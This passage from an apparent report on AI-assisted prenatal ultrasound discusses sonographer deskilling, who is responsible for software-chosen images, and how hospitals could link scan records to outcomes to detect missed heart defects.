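
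### Whether qualified staff lose skill

Elnaeem lists loss of skill among the main risks of relying on AI in ultrasound. Some of the people Della Ripa and colleagues interviewed worried that midwives who stopped feeling the abdomen to judge the baby's position and size might be unable to do so when the machine broke.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors, like sonographers, steer an instrument while watching a live picture. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the software and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload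 could explain some of the fall.

Which skills are at risk in prenatal scanning depends on the tool. A sonographer who uses software like that in PROMETHEUS still has to find each plane, but no longer practises choosing the best frame or placing calipers. Those skills matter when the software measures the wrong thing. With blind sweeps, the sonographer also loses practice in finding planes.

Regularly scanning without AI could help sonographers maintain their skills. A sonographer who does 400 anomaly scans a year could do one in ten without it. Based on the 9.3 minutes per scan that AI saved in PROMETHEUS, those 40 scans would take about six extra hours a year. It is unknown whether 40 would be enough. Supervisors could grade the images from these scans each year to see whether a sonographer's unaided work was getting worse.

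One obstetrician interviewed by Della Ripa and colleagues suggested teaching newcomers ordinary ultrasound before introducing AI, so that they could interpret the images themselves. This would reduce the saving in training time, one of the main attractions of AI for clinics with few staff.

### Who is responsible for an image the software chose

No professional or legal framework transfers any responsibility from people to software, according to Elnaeem. If the software selects a four-chamber picture and the sonographer accepts it, the sonographer is responsible for whether the picture is adequate. In the United States, a doctor interprets the images and signs the final report. In the UK, suitably qualified sonographers can issue reports themselves and are then responsible for the conclusions too.

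Whoever confirms the software's findings is vouching for every item in the report, but software can make this easy to do without much thought. BioticsAI, for example, has a button labelled "Confirm Screening Results" that fills in a report with the planes and structures found, according to the FDA.

In a review, Elnaeem advises sonographers to treat each automatic measurement as provisional, check that the calipers are on the right landmarks in the right plane, and measure again by hand if in doubt. Elnaeem also recommends that departments repeat their own checks after a software update, because an update can change how the tool behaves, and that records show when and how AI contributed to a scan. American professional standards already require a permanent record of every examination, with images labelled by patient, date, anatomical location and orientation. The recommendations specific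 to AI come from a single author, so they carry less weight than a professional body's rules.

A novice should follow ISUOG's ordinary rules for repeat scans and referral whatever the software shows, and shouldn't ignore something that looks wrong even if the software puts a green mark beside the view. Obstetricians interviewed by Della Ripa and colleagues wanted midwives to use AI only for screening, and to refer any doubtful finding for a detailed scan. Many health systems don't include ultrasound in midwives' official duties, so a midwife who follows this advice may still lack legal protection if the software is wrong.

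### How to find out which defects were missed

To learn whether a scan passed as normal missed a defect, a hospital has to find out what happened to the baby. It would need to link its scan records to diagnoses, operations and deaths in the months after birth, and include pregnancies that ended in termination or stillbirth. Huang and colleagues' linked registers are a national example.

Reviewers could then look at the scan of each affected baby and sort the misses into acquisition and recognition errors, as van Nisselrooij and colleagues did. To identify masked errors as well, they would need to know:

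- whether the sonographer used AI, and which version;
- which pictures the software approved or flagged;
- which of its suggestions the sonographer overruled;
- how experienced the sonographer was.

They would also need pictures or clips of the heart, which many English trusts don't keep.

A single hospital would have too few cases to notice a change in detection quickly. With 5,000 births a year, it would have about 25 to 40 babies with congenital heart disease annually. If detection fell from 64% to 54% after the hospital introduced AI, researchers would need about 375 affected babies from before the change and 375 from after it to have an 80% chance of showing the fall. That would take 9 to 15 years of births on each side. England has about 375 cases every five weeks, so national registers could reveal a problem that individual hospitals would miss, provided they recorded which scans used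 AI.

Hospitals could look for earlier warning signs while those results accumulate. Experts could grade a random sample of scans without knowing what the software had approved, and managers could compare those grades with the share of scans recorded as complete. If that share rose but the grades didn't, the software might be approving poor images.

Clinics without registers could still check some of a sweep tool's answers at birth, when staff can see how many babies there are and which way they are lying, and can weigh them. Structural defects are harder to follow up in these clinics, because a baby with a heart defect may die at home undiagnosed.
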